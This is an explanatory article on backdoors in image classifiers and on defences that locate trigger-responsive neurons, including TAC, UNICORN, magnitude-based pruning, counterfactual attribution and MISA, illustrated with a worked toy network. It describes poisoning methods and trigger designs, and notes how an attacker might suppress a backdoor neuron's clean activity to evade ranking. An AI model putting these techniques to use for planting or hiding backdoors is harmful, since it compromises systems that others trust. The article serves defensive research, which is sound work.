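# Locating the Neurons That Respond to a Backdoor Trigger

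## Backdoors in neural networks and the problem of finding them

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker puts into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network works as its owner expects. When the trigger is present, a backdoored image classifier typically assigns almost any image to a target class that the attacker chose. Many authors call a backdoor a "Trojan".

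The term "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means hidden code that admits anyone who types a secret password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied it to face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. In their example, an attacker adds a few doctored photographs to the training data of a system that guards a building. The system then identifies anyone wearing one particular pair of reading glasses as a person with access, while a different pair has no effect.

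Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished network, which gives attackers a chance to insert a backdoor. A careful user will measure the network's accuracy on held-out test images before accepting it, but this check does not reveal the backdoor because those images do not contain the trigger.

The trigger affects the output through the network's internal neurons, and in many backdoored networks a few of these neurons carry most of the effect. A defender who found them would have evidence of tampering and something specific to remove, but the defender has to find them without the trigger.

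### How a classifier arrives at a class

A classifier is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer $i$ this reads

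$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_0$ is the input image, $W_i$ and $b_i$ hold the weights and biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs agree with the labels of the training images.

Backdoor research on images usually studies convolutional networks. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small window of the previous layer, and many neurons apply the same weights, called a filter, at different positions. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which is in effect a map of where one pattern occurs in the image. In *BadNets*, one of the earliest papers on backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a digit classifier with 16 channels in its first convolutional layer and 32 in its second, followed by 512 ordinary neurons and ten outputs, one per digit.

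Those 512 neurons are its penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the output. Write $z_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ in that layer. The network's raw score for class $c$, the logit, is

$$\ell_c = \sum_i w_{ci} z_i + b_c,$$

and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. (A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.) The product $w_{ci} z_i$ is exactly what neuron $i$ adds to the score of class $c$, which makes this layer a natural starting point for attribution, the practice of putting a number on each neuron's contribution to an output.

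The formula also narrows down what a trigger can do. Suppose an image belongs to class $s$ and the attacker wants class $t$. The margin between the two is

$$\ell_t - \ell_s = \sum_i (w_{ti} - w_{si})\, z_i + (b_t - b_s),$$

and it has to become positive. The weights and biases stay fixed once training is over, so the trigger can act only through the activations $z_i$. It must raise neurons whose weight for $t$ exceeds their weight for $s$, or lower neurons with the opposite preference. One neuron with a large gap between the two weights could be enough. So could several hundred neurons with small gaps, and in that case there is no short list of culprits to find.

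### Planting the backdoor

The usual method is to poison the training data. Gu and colleagues took a random share of the training images, added the trigger to copies of them, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the network on the enlarged set. As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write it in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, the training then minimises a loss with two parts. For a single target class $t$ it is

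$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \sum_{\tilde{x}\in D_p} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), t).$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, $D$ is the set of clean images with their true labels, $D_p$ is the set of triggered images, and $L$ measures the disagreement between output and label. The left-hand sum is small when the network classifies clean images correctly, and the right-hand sum is small when it outputs $t$ whenever the trigger is present.

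An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a small part of the training data. In the digit experiments, the attack worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the data. Chen and colleagues achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of around 600,000. Their attacker knew neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the data. An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss or edit the finished weights by hand.

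Both parts of the loss depend only on the network's outputs. Gu and colleagues described an ideal backdoor as a second network that runs beside the normal one, looks only for the trigger, and overrides the normal output when it finds it. Since the buyer usually specifies the architecture, the attacker cannot add a second network and has to train the existing weights to detect the trigger. Whether the detector ends up in a few neurons or spread over many therefore has to be determined by experiment, and can differ between attacks.

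Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class because, with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would otherwise have a success rate of 10%. Improving either number alone is easy, but a defence has to lower the attack success rate while keeping clean accuracy roughly the same.

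### Triggers, targets and labels

The simplest trigger is a patch. The attacker chooses a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that marks where it goes, and replaces those pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

with $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel. One of the patches in the digit experiments was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. If the mask takes a value such as 0.2 in place of 1, the pattern shines faintly through the image and becomes a blended trigger, the form Chen and colleagues used for their glasses.

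Other triggers have no specific location in the image. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) studies networks from TrojAI, a U.S. government collection of backdoored and clean models. Some of the triggers in this collection are Instagram filters, such as Gotham and Nashville, which change every pixel, often by a lot, but leave the picture looking ordinary.

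*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. The method draws random displacements on a coarse grid of control points (four by four in the experiments), interpolates them smoothly over the whole image, and moves each pixel accordingly. In the paper's inspection test, people misjudged 28.0% of the images, compared with 7.7% or less for each of four earlier kinds of trigger.

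When Nguyen and Tran trained networks with the basic method, the networks learned to detect small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, and an existing defence caught them easily. The networks responded to the intended warp only after Nguyen and Tran added training images with other, random warps and correct labels. The feature that a backdoor neuron detects may therefore not be the trigger the attacker intended.

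Triggers can also differ from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator network to produce a separate pattern for each input, and trained the classifier to ignore patterns that belong to other images. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in all three datasets. With mismatched patterns, the classifier still gave the correct class for 88.16% of images on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 96.80% on a set of German traffic signs. The defender has no single pattern to reconstruct, but the margin formula above still applies because every pattern must raise the logit of the target class above the others.

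Attacks also differ in which class the network assigns to triggered inputs. An all-to-one backdoor makes it assign them all to the same target class. An all-to-all backdoor shifts each class to the next, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. Gu and colleagues got this to work on more than 99% of triggered digits. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) also describes source-specific backdoors, in which the trigger works only on images of one chosen class. These variants cause problems for defenses that search for one class that stands out. For example, Wang, Yao and colleagues assume in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that most classes are not targets, but every class is a target in an all-to-all backdoor.

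Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they mislabel images. In dirty-label poisoning, which Guo and colleagues call a corrupted-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks through the training set may notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that belong to the target class, so every label is correct, but the network can still learn to associate the trigger with that class.

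### The defender's position

The attack model that Sikka and colleagues set out is typical of work on locating backdoor neurons. The defender has the network's architecture, all its weights, and a small set of labelled clean inputs, which need not come from the training data. The defender does not have the training data and does not know the trigger, the source classes, the target class or the training method. A company that has bought a classifier from a supplier it does not fully trust is in roughly this position. Sikka and colleagues also assume that the attacker's trigger must keep working when it changes slightly, because a trigger that fails under a different camera angle is of little practical use.

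Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), consider both the usual setting and one in which the defender has the poisoned training set, which contains triggered images even if nobody has marked them. Other defenders can only submit inputs and read the outputs, so they cannot examine neurons directly.

Papers on defence pursue several aims under similar names, and a good result on one of them says little about the others.

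- Detection is a yes-or-no decision about a whole network: does it contain a backdoor?
- Localisation picks out the neurons or channels that carry the backdoor.
- Removal changes the network so that the trigger stops working and clean accuracy survives.

Wang and colleagues also have three goals, which they call detecting, identifying and mitigating, but by identifying they mean reconstructing the trigger, not finding neurons. To detect a backdoor, they search, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign all other images to that class, which does not require locating any neurons. A defender can also remove a backdoor without locating neurons, for example by retraining the whole network on clean data. Ranking neurons by how suspicious they look does not show that a network has a backdoor, because some neuron will rank highest even in a clean network.

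For localisation there is at least a precise definition of success. Zheng and colleagues measure the backdoor loss $L_{bd}$, the average disagreement between the network's outputs on triggered inputs and the true labels of those inputs. It is high while the backdoor works. The sensitivity of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ is the amount by which the loss falls when they prune that neuron, that is, set its weights to zero:

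$$\alpha(l,k) = L_{bd}(F) - L_{bd}(F_{-(l,k)}).$$

Backdoor neurons are those whose sensitivity exceeds a chosen threshold, where a "neuron" in a convolutional layer means a whole channel. The definition is useful to researchers, who plant the backdoors themselves and can check their answers. A defender cannot apply it because it requires triggered inputs. It also tests neurons one at a time, so if either of two neurons could carry the backdoor alone, pruning just one would barely change the loss, and the definition would miss both.

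### The neurons in the traffic-sign network

The idea that a backdoor might sit in identifiable neurons goes back to *BadNets*. After experimenting with digit images, Gu and colleagues used a U.S. dataset of 8,612 traffic-sign images, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They labelled stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs and trained a separate network for each trigger.

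| Network | Average clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They also trained a network to assign a random wrong class to any sign with a yellow square on it. Its accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the square. A network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of the signs with the square correctly, so the square itself hides little of the sign.

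In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first convolutional layer that seemed dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. They therefore looked at the last convolutional layer of the random-class network and took the difference between its average activations on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of neurons stood out. Gu and colleagues report that these neurons are active if and only if the trigger is present, and that the trigger doesn't affect the others. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because a difference between two averages cannot show what happens on each image.

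A second experiment is more convincing because it intervenes on the neurons. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored U.S. network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish traffic signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The Swedish network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. They then repeated the experiment with the input weights of the three suspect groups multiplied by a factor $k$. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1% with $k=20$ and to 30.8% with $k=100$. Amplifying these neurons made the backdoor stronger, so they do take part in it.

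Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3% and then 59.4%. A neuron that stayed at zero on clean images would mostly remain there when its input weights grew, so the drop suggests that the suspected neurons were somewhat active on clean Swedish signs.

Gu and colleagues could make their comparison because they had the trigger. They suggested that defenders, who do not have it, look for parts of the network that never become active during validation. This works only if backdoor neurons are inactive on clean data, but Sikka and colleagues report that trigger neurons are also active on clean inputs of the target class.

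## Neurons that respond to the trigger and to the target class

Researchers who have the trigger can measure which neurons respond to it and whether the same neurons are active on clean images. If they are, clean images can help locate the backdoor even without the trigger.

### Trigger-activated change

The most direct measurement runs the same image through the network twice, once with the trigger and once without, and compares the activations. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, named the result the trigger-activated change (TAC). Write $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ for the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$ on image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ for the same image with the trigger applied. Over a set $D$ of test images,

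$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2 .$$

A channel outputs a map of many numbers, and the norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences) reduces the change in the whole map to one number. The two images in a pair differ only in the trigger, so this change doesn't include ordinary variation between photographs.

Zheng and colleagues first measured TAC in a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, which they had trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. In some layers, a few channels had a far higher TAC than the rest. The paper treats these as potential backdoor channels. The word "potential" is needed because TAC measures how much the trigger changes a channel but not how much that change affects the prediction.

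*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that keeps the sign, which shows whether the trigger raises or lowers the neuron's activation. For neuron $i$, it is the average of $f_i(\delta(x)) - f_i(x)$. When the clean and triggered sets contain the same images, this equals the difference between average activations that Gu and colleagues took in their traffic-sign network. The drawback is that opposite changes on different images cancel, which cannot happen in the version with the norm.

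In the penultimate layer the signed version has a simple connection to the output. Since the logits are weighted sums of the activations, the trigger's average effect on the logit of the target class $t$ is

$$\Delta \ell_t = \sum_i w_{ti}\,\mathrm{TAC}_i .$$

Iwahana and colleagues approximate the network's output on a triggered image by adding the vector of TAC values to the clean image's activations and applying the last layer. The result is not exact because the change in a single image's activations can differ from the average.

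They also call TAC an "oracle metric" because calculating it requires the trigger. Researchers can use TAC as a reference, comparing its ranking of the neurons with the ranking from a method that doesn't use the trigger. According to Iwahana and colleagues, the scores of existing trigger-free methods often agree poorly with TAC.

The pruning sensitivity defined in *Pre-activation Distributions* could serve the same purpose, but it requires a new run over the triggered test images for every pruned neuron, whereas TAC needs two runs in total. TAC also detects pairs of neurons that can compensate for each other, which pruning sensitivity misses. However, TAC gives a high value to a neuron that reacts strongly to the trigger even if it has no influence on the target logit. A good match with TAC is therefore evidence that a method has found the neurons that react to the trigger, but only a pruning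 or replacement test can show that the backdoor depends on them.

### Keeping the trigger's activations and replacing the rest

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) ran a replacement test in *UNICORN*. They split a network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, $h$, turns the image $x$ into a vector of activations $A = h(x)$, and the second part, $g$, turns $A$ into a prediction. They wrote $A$ as the sum of a compromised part $A_c$ and a benign part $A_b$.

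The compromised part lies along the direction in which the trigger changes the activations most. If $u(x)$ is the length of the projection of $h(x)$ onto a unit vector $u$, this direction is the $u$ that maximises

$$\left\| u(\tilde{x}) - u(x) \right\|,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the triggered version of $x$. The idea extends TAC from single neurons to combinations of them. For the average change over many images, the best direction is simply the vector of signed TAC values, scaled to length one. The benign part lies along directions that the trigger hardly affects. Wang and colleagues claim that once $A_c$ has the value that the trigger produces, $g$ predicts the target class whatever $A_b$ is.

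They tested the claim on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a yellow 3×3-pixel patch in the upper right corner as the trigger. For triggered images, they kept the compromised activations and replaced the benign ones with benign activations from 100 randomly chosen clean images. The attack still succeeded 95.32% of the time.

In this network, the trigger-related activations are enough for the attack to work, and the rest of the representation can come from a different picture. This finding is more significant if the compromised part is small, since keeping nearly the whole layer would preserve any attack. Wang and colleagues built a trigger-reconstruction method on the finding, and by default they limit the compromised part to 10% of the layer's representation.

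They describe the two parts as "disentangled", but the experiment supports only one direction of that claim, because it varies the benign part and holds the compromised part fixed. The compromised activations may well contribute to clean predictions too. Testing this would mean removing the compromised part from clean images and measuring the loss of clean accuracy. The experiment also covers only one attack on one network.

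### How one neuron can have two uses

There is a simple reason to expect some double use. During dirty-label training, clean images of the target class and triggered images carry the same label $t$. For an image with that label, the usual loss is $L = -\log p_t$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. Its derivative with respect to the activation of penultimate neuron $i$ is

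$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = -\Big(w_{ti} - \sum_c p_c w_{ci}\Big).$$

Raising neuron $i$ therefore lowers the loss whenever its weight for $t$ exceeds its average weight across all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. The formula is the same for a real member of class $t$ and a triggered image from another class, so both push the earlier layers to raise the neurons that have a large weight to the target logit.

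A neuron that raises the logit for $t$ can respond to both the trigger and the target class with little increase in the loss. Training discourages it from responding to clean images of other classes, because there it would raise the wrong logit. The same neuron need not respond to both the trigger and the target class, since a large network has room for separate neurons.

A hypothetical network with four penultimate neurons and three classes illustrates the effect. Its output weights are (2, 0, 0, 0) for class A, (0, 2, 0, 0) for class B and (0, 0, 1, 3) for the target class T, with no biases. The trigger raises neuron 4's activation to 3 and leaves the other three neurons unchanged.

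| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Logit A | Logit B | Logit T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Clean B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Clean T | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Triggered A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 9.2 |

The network classifies all three clean inputs correctly. Adding the trigger to the A-input raises the logit of T from 1.4 to 9.2, above class A's logit of 6. Neuron 4 has a TAC of 2.6 on A- and B-inputs, which multiplied by its weight of 3 gives the increase of 7.8. The other neurons have a TAC of zero. The replacement test from *UNICORN* would also succeed. If neuron 4 is held at 3 and the other activations are taken from the B-input, T has the highest logit, at 9.2 against 6.

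Neuron 4 also contributes 3 × 1 = 3 to the T logit of 6 on the clean T-input, as much as neuron 3, whose activation is three times as high. Neuron 4 therefore accounts for the whole backdoor effect and half of the clean evidence for T.

### Silence on clean inputs

The opposing view is that backdoor neurons stay inactive until the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues reported this for their traffic-sign network, based on average activations. Fine-Pruning relies on the same assumption. This defence prunes the neurons least active on clean data and then briefly retrains the network.

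Iwahana and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning against six attacks on CIFAR-10. It reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 0.24% and 13.96% for five of them, but left it at 100% for BadNets. The five successes are weak evidence for dormancy because retraining may have caused much of the reduction. The BadNets failure is more informative because, with a pruning quota of a fifth of the neurons, the least active ones apparently did not include enough of the backdoor to disable it.

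Successful pruning would not show that the pruned neuron was dormant on clean inputs. If the three classes are equally common, neuron 4 in the invented network has an average clean activation of 0.6, compared with 1.3 for neurons 1 and 2 and 1.13 for neuron 3. A defender who prunes the least active neuron therefore removes the backdoor, even though neuron 4 is active on every clean input, most strongly on those from class T.

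Sikka and colleagues argue that the neurons encoding the trigger are "poly-semantic", meaning they respond to more than one kind of pattern. As part of their evidence, they calculated how much each neuron in the penultimate layer of one backdoored network contributed to the target class on triggered and clean images. The neurons that contributed strongly on triggered images also contributed strongly on clean ones. For one of these, neuron 137, they mapped which parts of an image activated it. The maps highlighted both the trigger and other parts of the image.

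Attribution differs from activation, however. In its simplest form, a neuron's attribution in this layer is its weight multiplied by its activation. On the clean A-input, neuron 4 accounts for 1.2 of T's logit of 1.4, although its activation is only 0.4, compared with 3 when the trigger is present. A large weight can thus give a weakly responding neuron a high attribution for the target class. The attributions that Sikka and colleagues found suggest that the neurons are not completely silent on clean images of the target class, since a neuron with zero activation would have zero attribution by this measure. They do not establish that the neurons respond strongly to those images. The maps come closer to showing a second pattern that excites the neuron, but they cover only one neuron.

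### Filters that affect both losses

Pruning offers a way to measure use without relying on activations or attributions. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed convolutional filters one at a time and recorded two numbers for each. The clean loss change (CLC) is the increase in the loss on clean images with their true labels. The backdoor loss change (BLC) is the increase in the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels. For filter $j$ in layer $i$,

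$$\mathrm{CLC} = L_{\text{clean}}(F_{-(i,j)}) - L_{\text{clean}}(F), \qquad \mathrm{BLC} = L_{\text{target}}(F_{-(i,j)}) - L_{\text{target}}(F),$$

where $F_{-(i,j)}$ is the network without that filter. A positive CLC means that the filter helped with clean images, and a positive BLC means that it helped the attack.

Li and colleagues plotted both numbers for shallow and deep layers of ResNet-18 networks with six backdoors: BadNets, Trojan, a blended trigger, a clean-label attack, the input-aware attack and WaNet. They call filters with positive values for both numbers hybrid filters, and distinguish them from backdoor filters (which matter mainly for the attack), clean filters (which matter mainly for ordinary accuracy) and redundant filters (which matter for neither).

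This is causal evidence that parts of a network can have two uses, and it covers more attacks than the attributions do. It is weaker evidence about the target class, because the clean loss is averaged over all classes. A hybrid filter might help the network recognise trucks when the attacker's target is frogs. A filter with a CLC barely above zero also counts as hybrid unless the researcher sets a higher threshold.

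By this test, neuron 4 in the invented network is a hybrid. Removing neuron 4 raises the loss for the attacker's label on a triggered A-input from 0.04 to 5.81, and raises the average loss on the three clean inputs from 0.015 to 0.073. The network still classifies all three clean inputs correctly, so a researcher who looked only at clean accuracy would conclude that neuron 4 had no clean function.

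Li and colleagues instead interpret a hybrid filter as a mixture of separate parts. They assume that the smaller units inside a filter belong either to the clean task or to the backdoor, and that shared units are rare enough to leave out of the model. They justify this by arguing that the two tasks are independent, since an attacker designs a backdoor not to disturb clean accuracy. But a backdoor can leave clean accuracy intact and still use the same parameters as the clean task. For example, both tasks use the single weight of 3 between neuron 4 and class T. Because the experiment removes whole filters, it cannot show whether the units inside a hybrid are separate or shared.

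Their defence depends on the assumption. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the network does not need, so the size of a filter's weights should roughly track its usefulness. If a filter also contains weights for the backdoor, it will be larger than its clean contribution warrants. In the plots, most backdoor filters did have larger weights than clean filters with the same CLC. Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning uses this mismatch in three steps, all with clean data:

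1. It changes the weights so that the clean loss rises while the weights shrink, which weakens clean neurons faster than backdoor neurons.
2. It gives each filter a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and minimises the clean loss plus a penalty proportional to $m$ times the filter's weight norm. Large filters with little clean use end up with low masks.
3. Returning to the original network, it lets a second set of masks grow from 1 to 2 as far as the clean loss allows. This protects the clean filters, and those hybrids, that ordinary accuracy depends on.

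The defence adds the two sets of masks and prunes the filters with the lowest totals. The second step alone was enough against BadNets and WaNet, but it could not fully remove some more advanced backdoors, such as those of DFST and LIRA, whose filters can have small weights and resemble redundant ones. The defence includes the third step because pruning every filter that the backdoor uses at all would also reduce clean accuracy.

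The defender can also use this mismatch to detect a backdoor. They rank the filters by weight norm and by CLC, and calculate how well the two rankings agree before and after the first step. In a clean network, the agreement should stay about the same because all the filters shrink at about the same rate. A sharp drop in agreement indicates a backdoor.

### Overlap between triggered images and the target class

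Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) make the most direct comparison between the trigger's features and the target class's own in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, and their result appears to contradict Sikka and colleagues. Their method looks for backdoors while suppressing a class's natural features. This works only if the trigger's features are mostly different, so they measured how similar the two sets are.

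For each class $t$ they first learn a mask $v_t$ over the activations of a layer. The classifier should recognise the class from the activations that the mask keeps and fail to recognise it from the remainder. If $S(x)$ is the vector of activations on image $x$, and $D_t$ a small set of clean images of class $t$, the overlap of an image $z$ with the class is

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t} \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(S(z),\; v_t \odot S(x)\big)\Big).$$

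The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues calculated the average overlap in four layers, from the 5th to the 17th, for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the values for the 17th layer, the deepest of the four. Its middle column comes from a separate comparison, whose values for clean target-class images match those for the 17th layer exactly.

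| Attack | Triggered images of other classes | Clean images of other classes | Clean images of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Single pixel | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Input-aware | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
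| BppAttack (coarser colour values) | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

For six attacks, triggered images resemble the target class much less than its real members do, and no more than clean images of other classes do. The network predicts the target class for them without representing them as typical members of it.

With the input-aware attack and BppAttack, by contrast, the trigger more than doubles the overlap, to within 0.16 and 0.10, respectively, of the value for real members of the class. In these attacks, the trigger seems to work largely through features that the target class already has. The network architecture alone does not explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues used the same one for WaNet, where the overlap stayed low.

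The overlap also depends on the depth of the layer. In the 5th layer, the overlap for the chessboard trigger was 0.40 for both triggered images and clean images of the target class, so features at that depth hardly separate the two. The input-aware trigger's overlap rose steadily with depth, from 0.23 in the 5th layer to 0.58 in the 17th.

A low overlap does not rule out shared neurons. In the invented network, if the mask for T keeps neurons 3 and 4, the triggered A-input has an overlap of 0.27 with the T-input, compared with 0.98 for the T-input with itself. The overlap is low even though one neuron carries the backdoor and supplies half of T's clean logit, because the cosine compares whole patterns. In the triggered input, neuron 1 still responds strongly, as it does to an A-image, and neuron 3 still responds weakly.

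The trigger raises the overlap from 0.10 to 0.27 in the invented network, but it did not raise the overlap in six of the eight real networks. Those six backdoors therefore probably do not work mainly by switching on the target class's own features. A few neurons could still respond to both the trigger and the target class, hidden by larger changes elsewhere in the layer.

The strict form of the dormancy view, in which backdoor neurons are always inactive without the trigger, conflicts with two findings. Such neurons could not produce the clean attributions that Sikka and colleagues observed, or the clean loss changes of the hybrid filters. A low overlap is compatible with both findings. Comparing the average activation of high-TAC neurons on clean images of the target class with that on other classes, over many attacks, is a simpler measurement that would settle the remaining question.

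The attacker also has some influence over how much the neurons overlap. Yang and colleagues chose "dog" as the target class and made a trigger from its features by blending random pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. At a blending ratio of 0.2, the overlap was 0.40, compared with 0.67 for real dogs, and the attack succeeded on 88.33% of triggered images. At a ratio of 0.8, the overlap rose to 0.64 and the attack always succeeded, but the dog's face was plainly visible in the images.

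## Finding suspect neurons by relative attribution on clean inputs

If backdoor neurons are at least slightly active on clean images, those images can help locate the backdoor. Sikka and colleagues based a detection method on this idea in 2020, and a revised version appeared at an IEEE conference on assured autonomy in 2023. The method ranks penultimate-layer neurons by how much they contribute to classes the network did not predict, then excites the top-ranked neurons and records how quickly accuracy falls.

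### A ranking for every class

For networks that classify handwritten digits, Sikka and colleagues used 200 clean images, 20 per digit. The ranking takes four steps:

1. Run each clean image $x$ through the network and record the penultimate activations $z_i(x)$.
2. Choose a class $c$ and calculate how much each neuron contributes to $c$ on images that the network assigns to some other class. This is counterfactual attribution.
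3. Average each neuron's attribution over the images.
4. Sort the neurons by this average, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other class, because any of them could be the target.

A ten-class network therefore has ten rankings. Sikka and colleagues call the top-ranked neurons "ghost neurons" because they can be signs of a trigger that is not in the image. The rankings use relative attribution, which compares a neuron's attribution with those of the other neurons, because logit sizes vary between networks and classes.

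In the last layer, neuron $i$ contributes $w_{ci} z_i$ to the logit of class $c$. The weight is the same for every image, so the average over a set of clean images $X$ simplifies to

$$\alpha_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} w_{ci}\, z_i(x) = w_{ci}\,\bar z_i ,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the neuron's mean activation. In this layer the whole procedure amounts to multiplying each neuron's mean clean activation by its weight to the class. The mean activations barely change from one class to the next, so the rankings differ mainly because of the weights.

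Sikka and colleagues describe ghost neurons as having consistently high attribution across clean images, but an average does not test consistency, because a few images with very high values can put a neuron at the top of the ranking. Images that belong to class $c$ are the most likely to do this, which is a reason to leave them out. In the invented four-neuron network, neuron 4's average contribution to T is six times neuron 3's on clean A- and B-inputs (1.2 against 0.2), but only 1.6 times neuron 3's when the clean T-input is included (1.8 against 1.13).

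### Why the predicted class hides the backdoor

Attribution methods usually explain the prediction a network made. On the clean A-input, the invented network predicts A, and neuron 1 supplies all 6 points of A's logit. Neuron 4 has a weight of zero to A, so its attribution is zero. The backdoor depends on the weights to the target class, T. These weights affect T's logit on every image but do not affect A's logit, so an explanation of the prediction A leaves them out.

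Clean images of the target class don't solve the problem, even though the network predicts T for them. The ordinary evidence for T is strong on these images, and neurons 3 and 4 contribute 3 points each, so their contributions don't distinguish the backdoor neuron from the ordinary one.

For comparison, a benign network has the same activations, but its weights to T are (0, 0, 2, 0.5) instead of (0, 0, 1, 3). Raising neuron 4 to 3 on the A-input would bring T's logit to only 1.9, well below A's 6, so this network has no backdoor. The table shows how much neurons 3 and 4 contribute to T in both networks (neurons 1 and 2 contribute nothing).

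| Network | Input | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Logit T | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Clean A or B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Neuron 4, 86% |
| Backdoored | Clean T | 3 | 3 | 6 | Tie, 50% each |
| Benign | Clean A or B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Neuron 3, 67% |
| Benign | Clean T | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Neuron 3, 92% |

On images of other classes, the genuine evidence for T is weak, and neuron 4's large weight makes its small activation stand out. The ranking finds the right neuron in the backdoored network but can't show which of the two networks has the backdoor, because the benign network also has a clear top neuron, and its 67% is not far from the backdoored network's 86%. Sikka and colleagues use the excitation step to distinguish the two networks.

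The result also depends on neuron 4's activation of 0.4 on clean images. If that activation fell below 0.067, neuron 4 would contribute less than neuron 3 and no longer rank first, but the trigger would work as before. An attacker who controls training could try to cause this by penalising the neuron's activity on clean images.

When an image contains the trigger, attributions should be computed for the class the network predicts. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this to monitor networks already in use. It computes attributions for each incoming image and checks them with an anomaly detector trained on attributions from clean images. If the detector flags an image, MISA takes the features whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean and copies their values into 100 clean images. It reports a trigger if at least half of these images switch to the class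 predicted for the flagged image. The method's AUC was 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A buyer can't use it to check a network before deployment, because no triggered image has arrived yet.

Kiourti and colleagues also tested the detector on raw activations from the last activation layer instead of attributions. It flagged 63.4% to 75.8% of triggered images and 70.1% to 100% of clean ones, depending on the dataset. With attributions, it flagged at least 99% of triggered images and about 70% of clean ones, and the copying step removed most of these false alarms. Attribution helped because it reflects what the rest of the network does with an activation.

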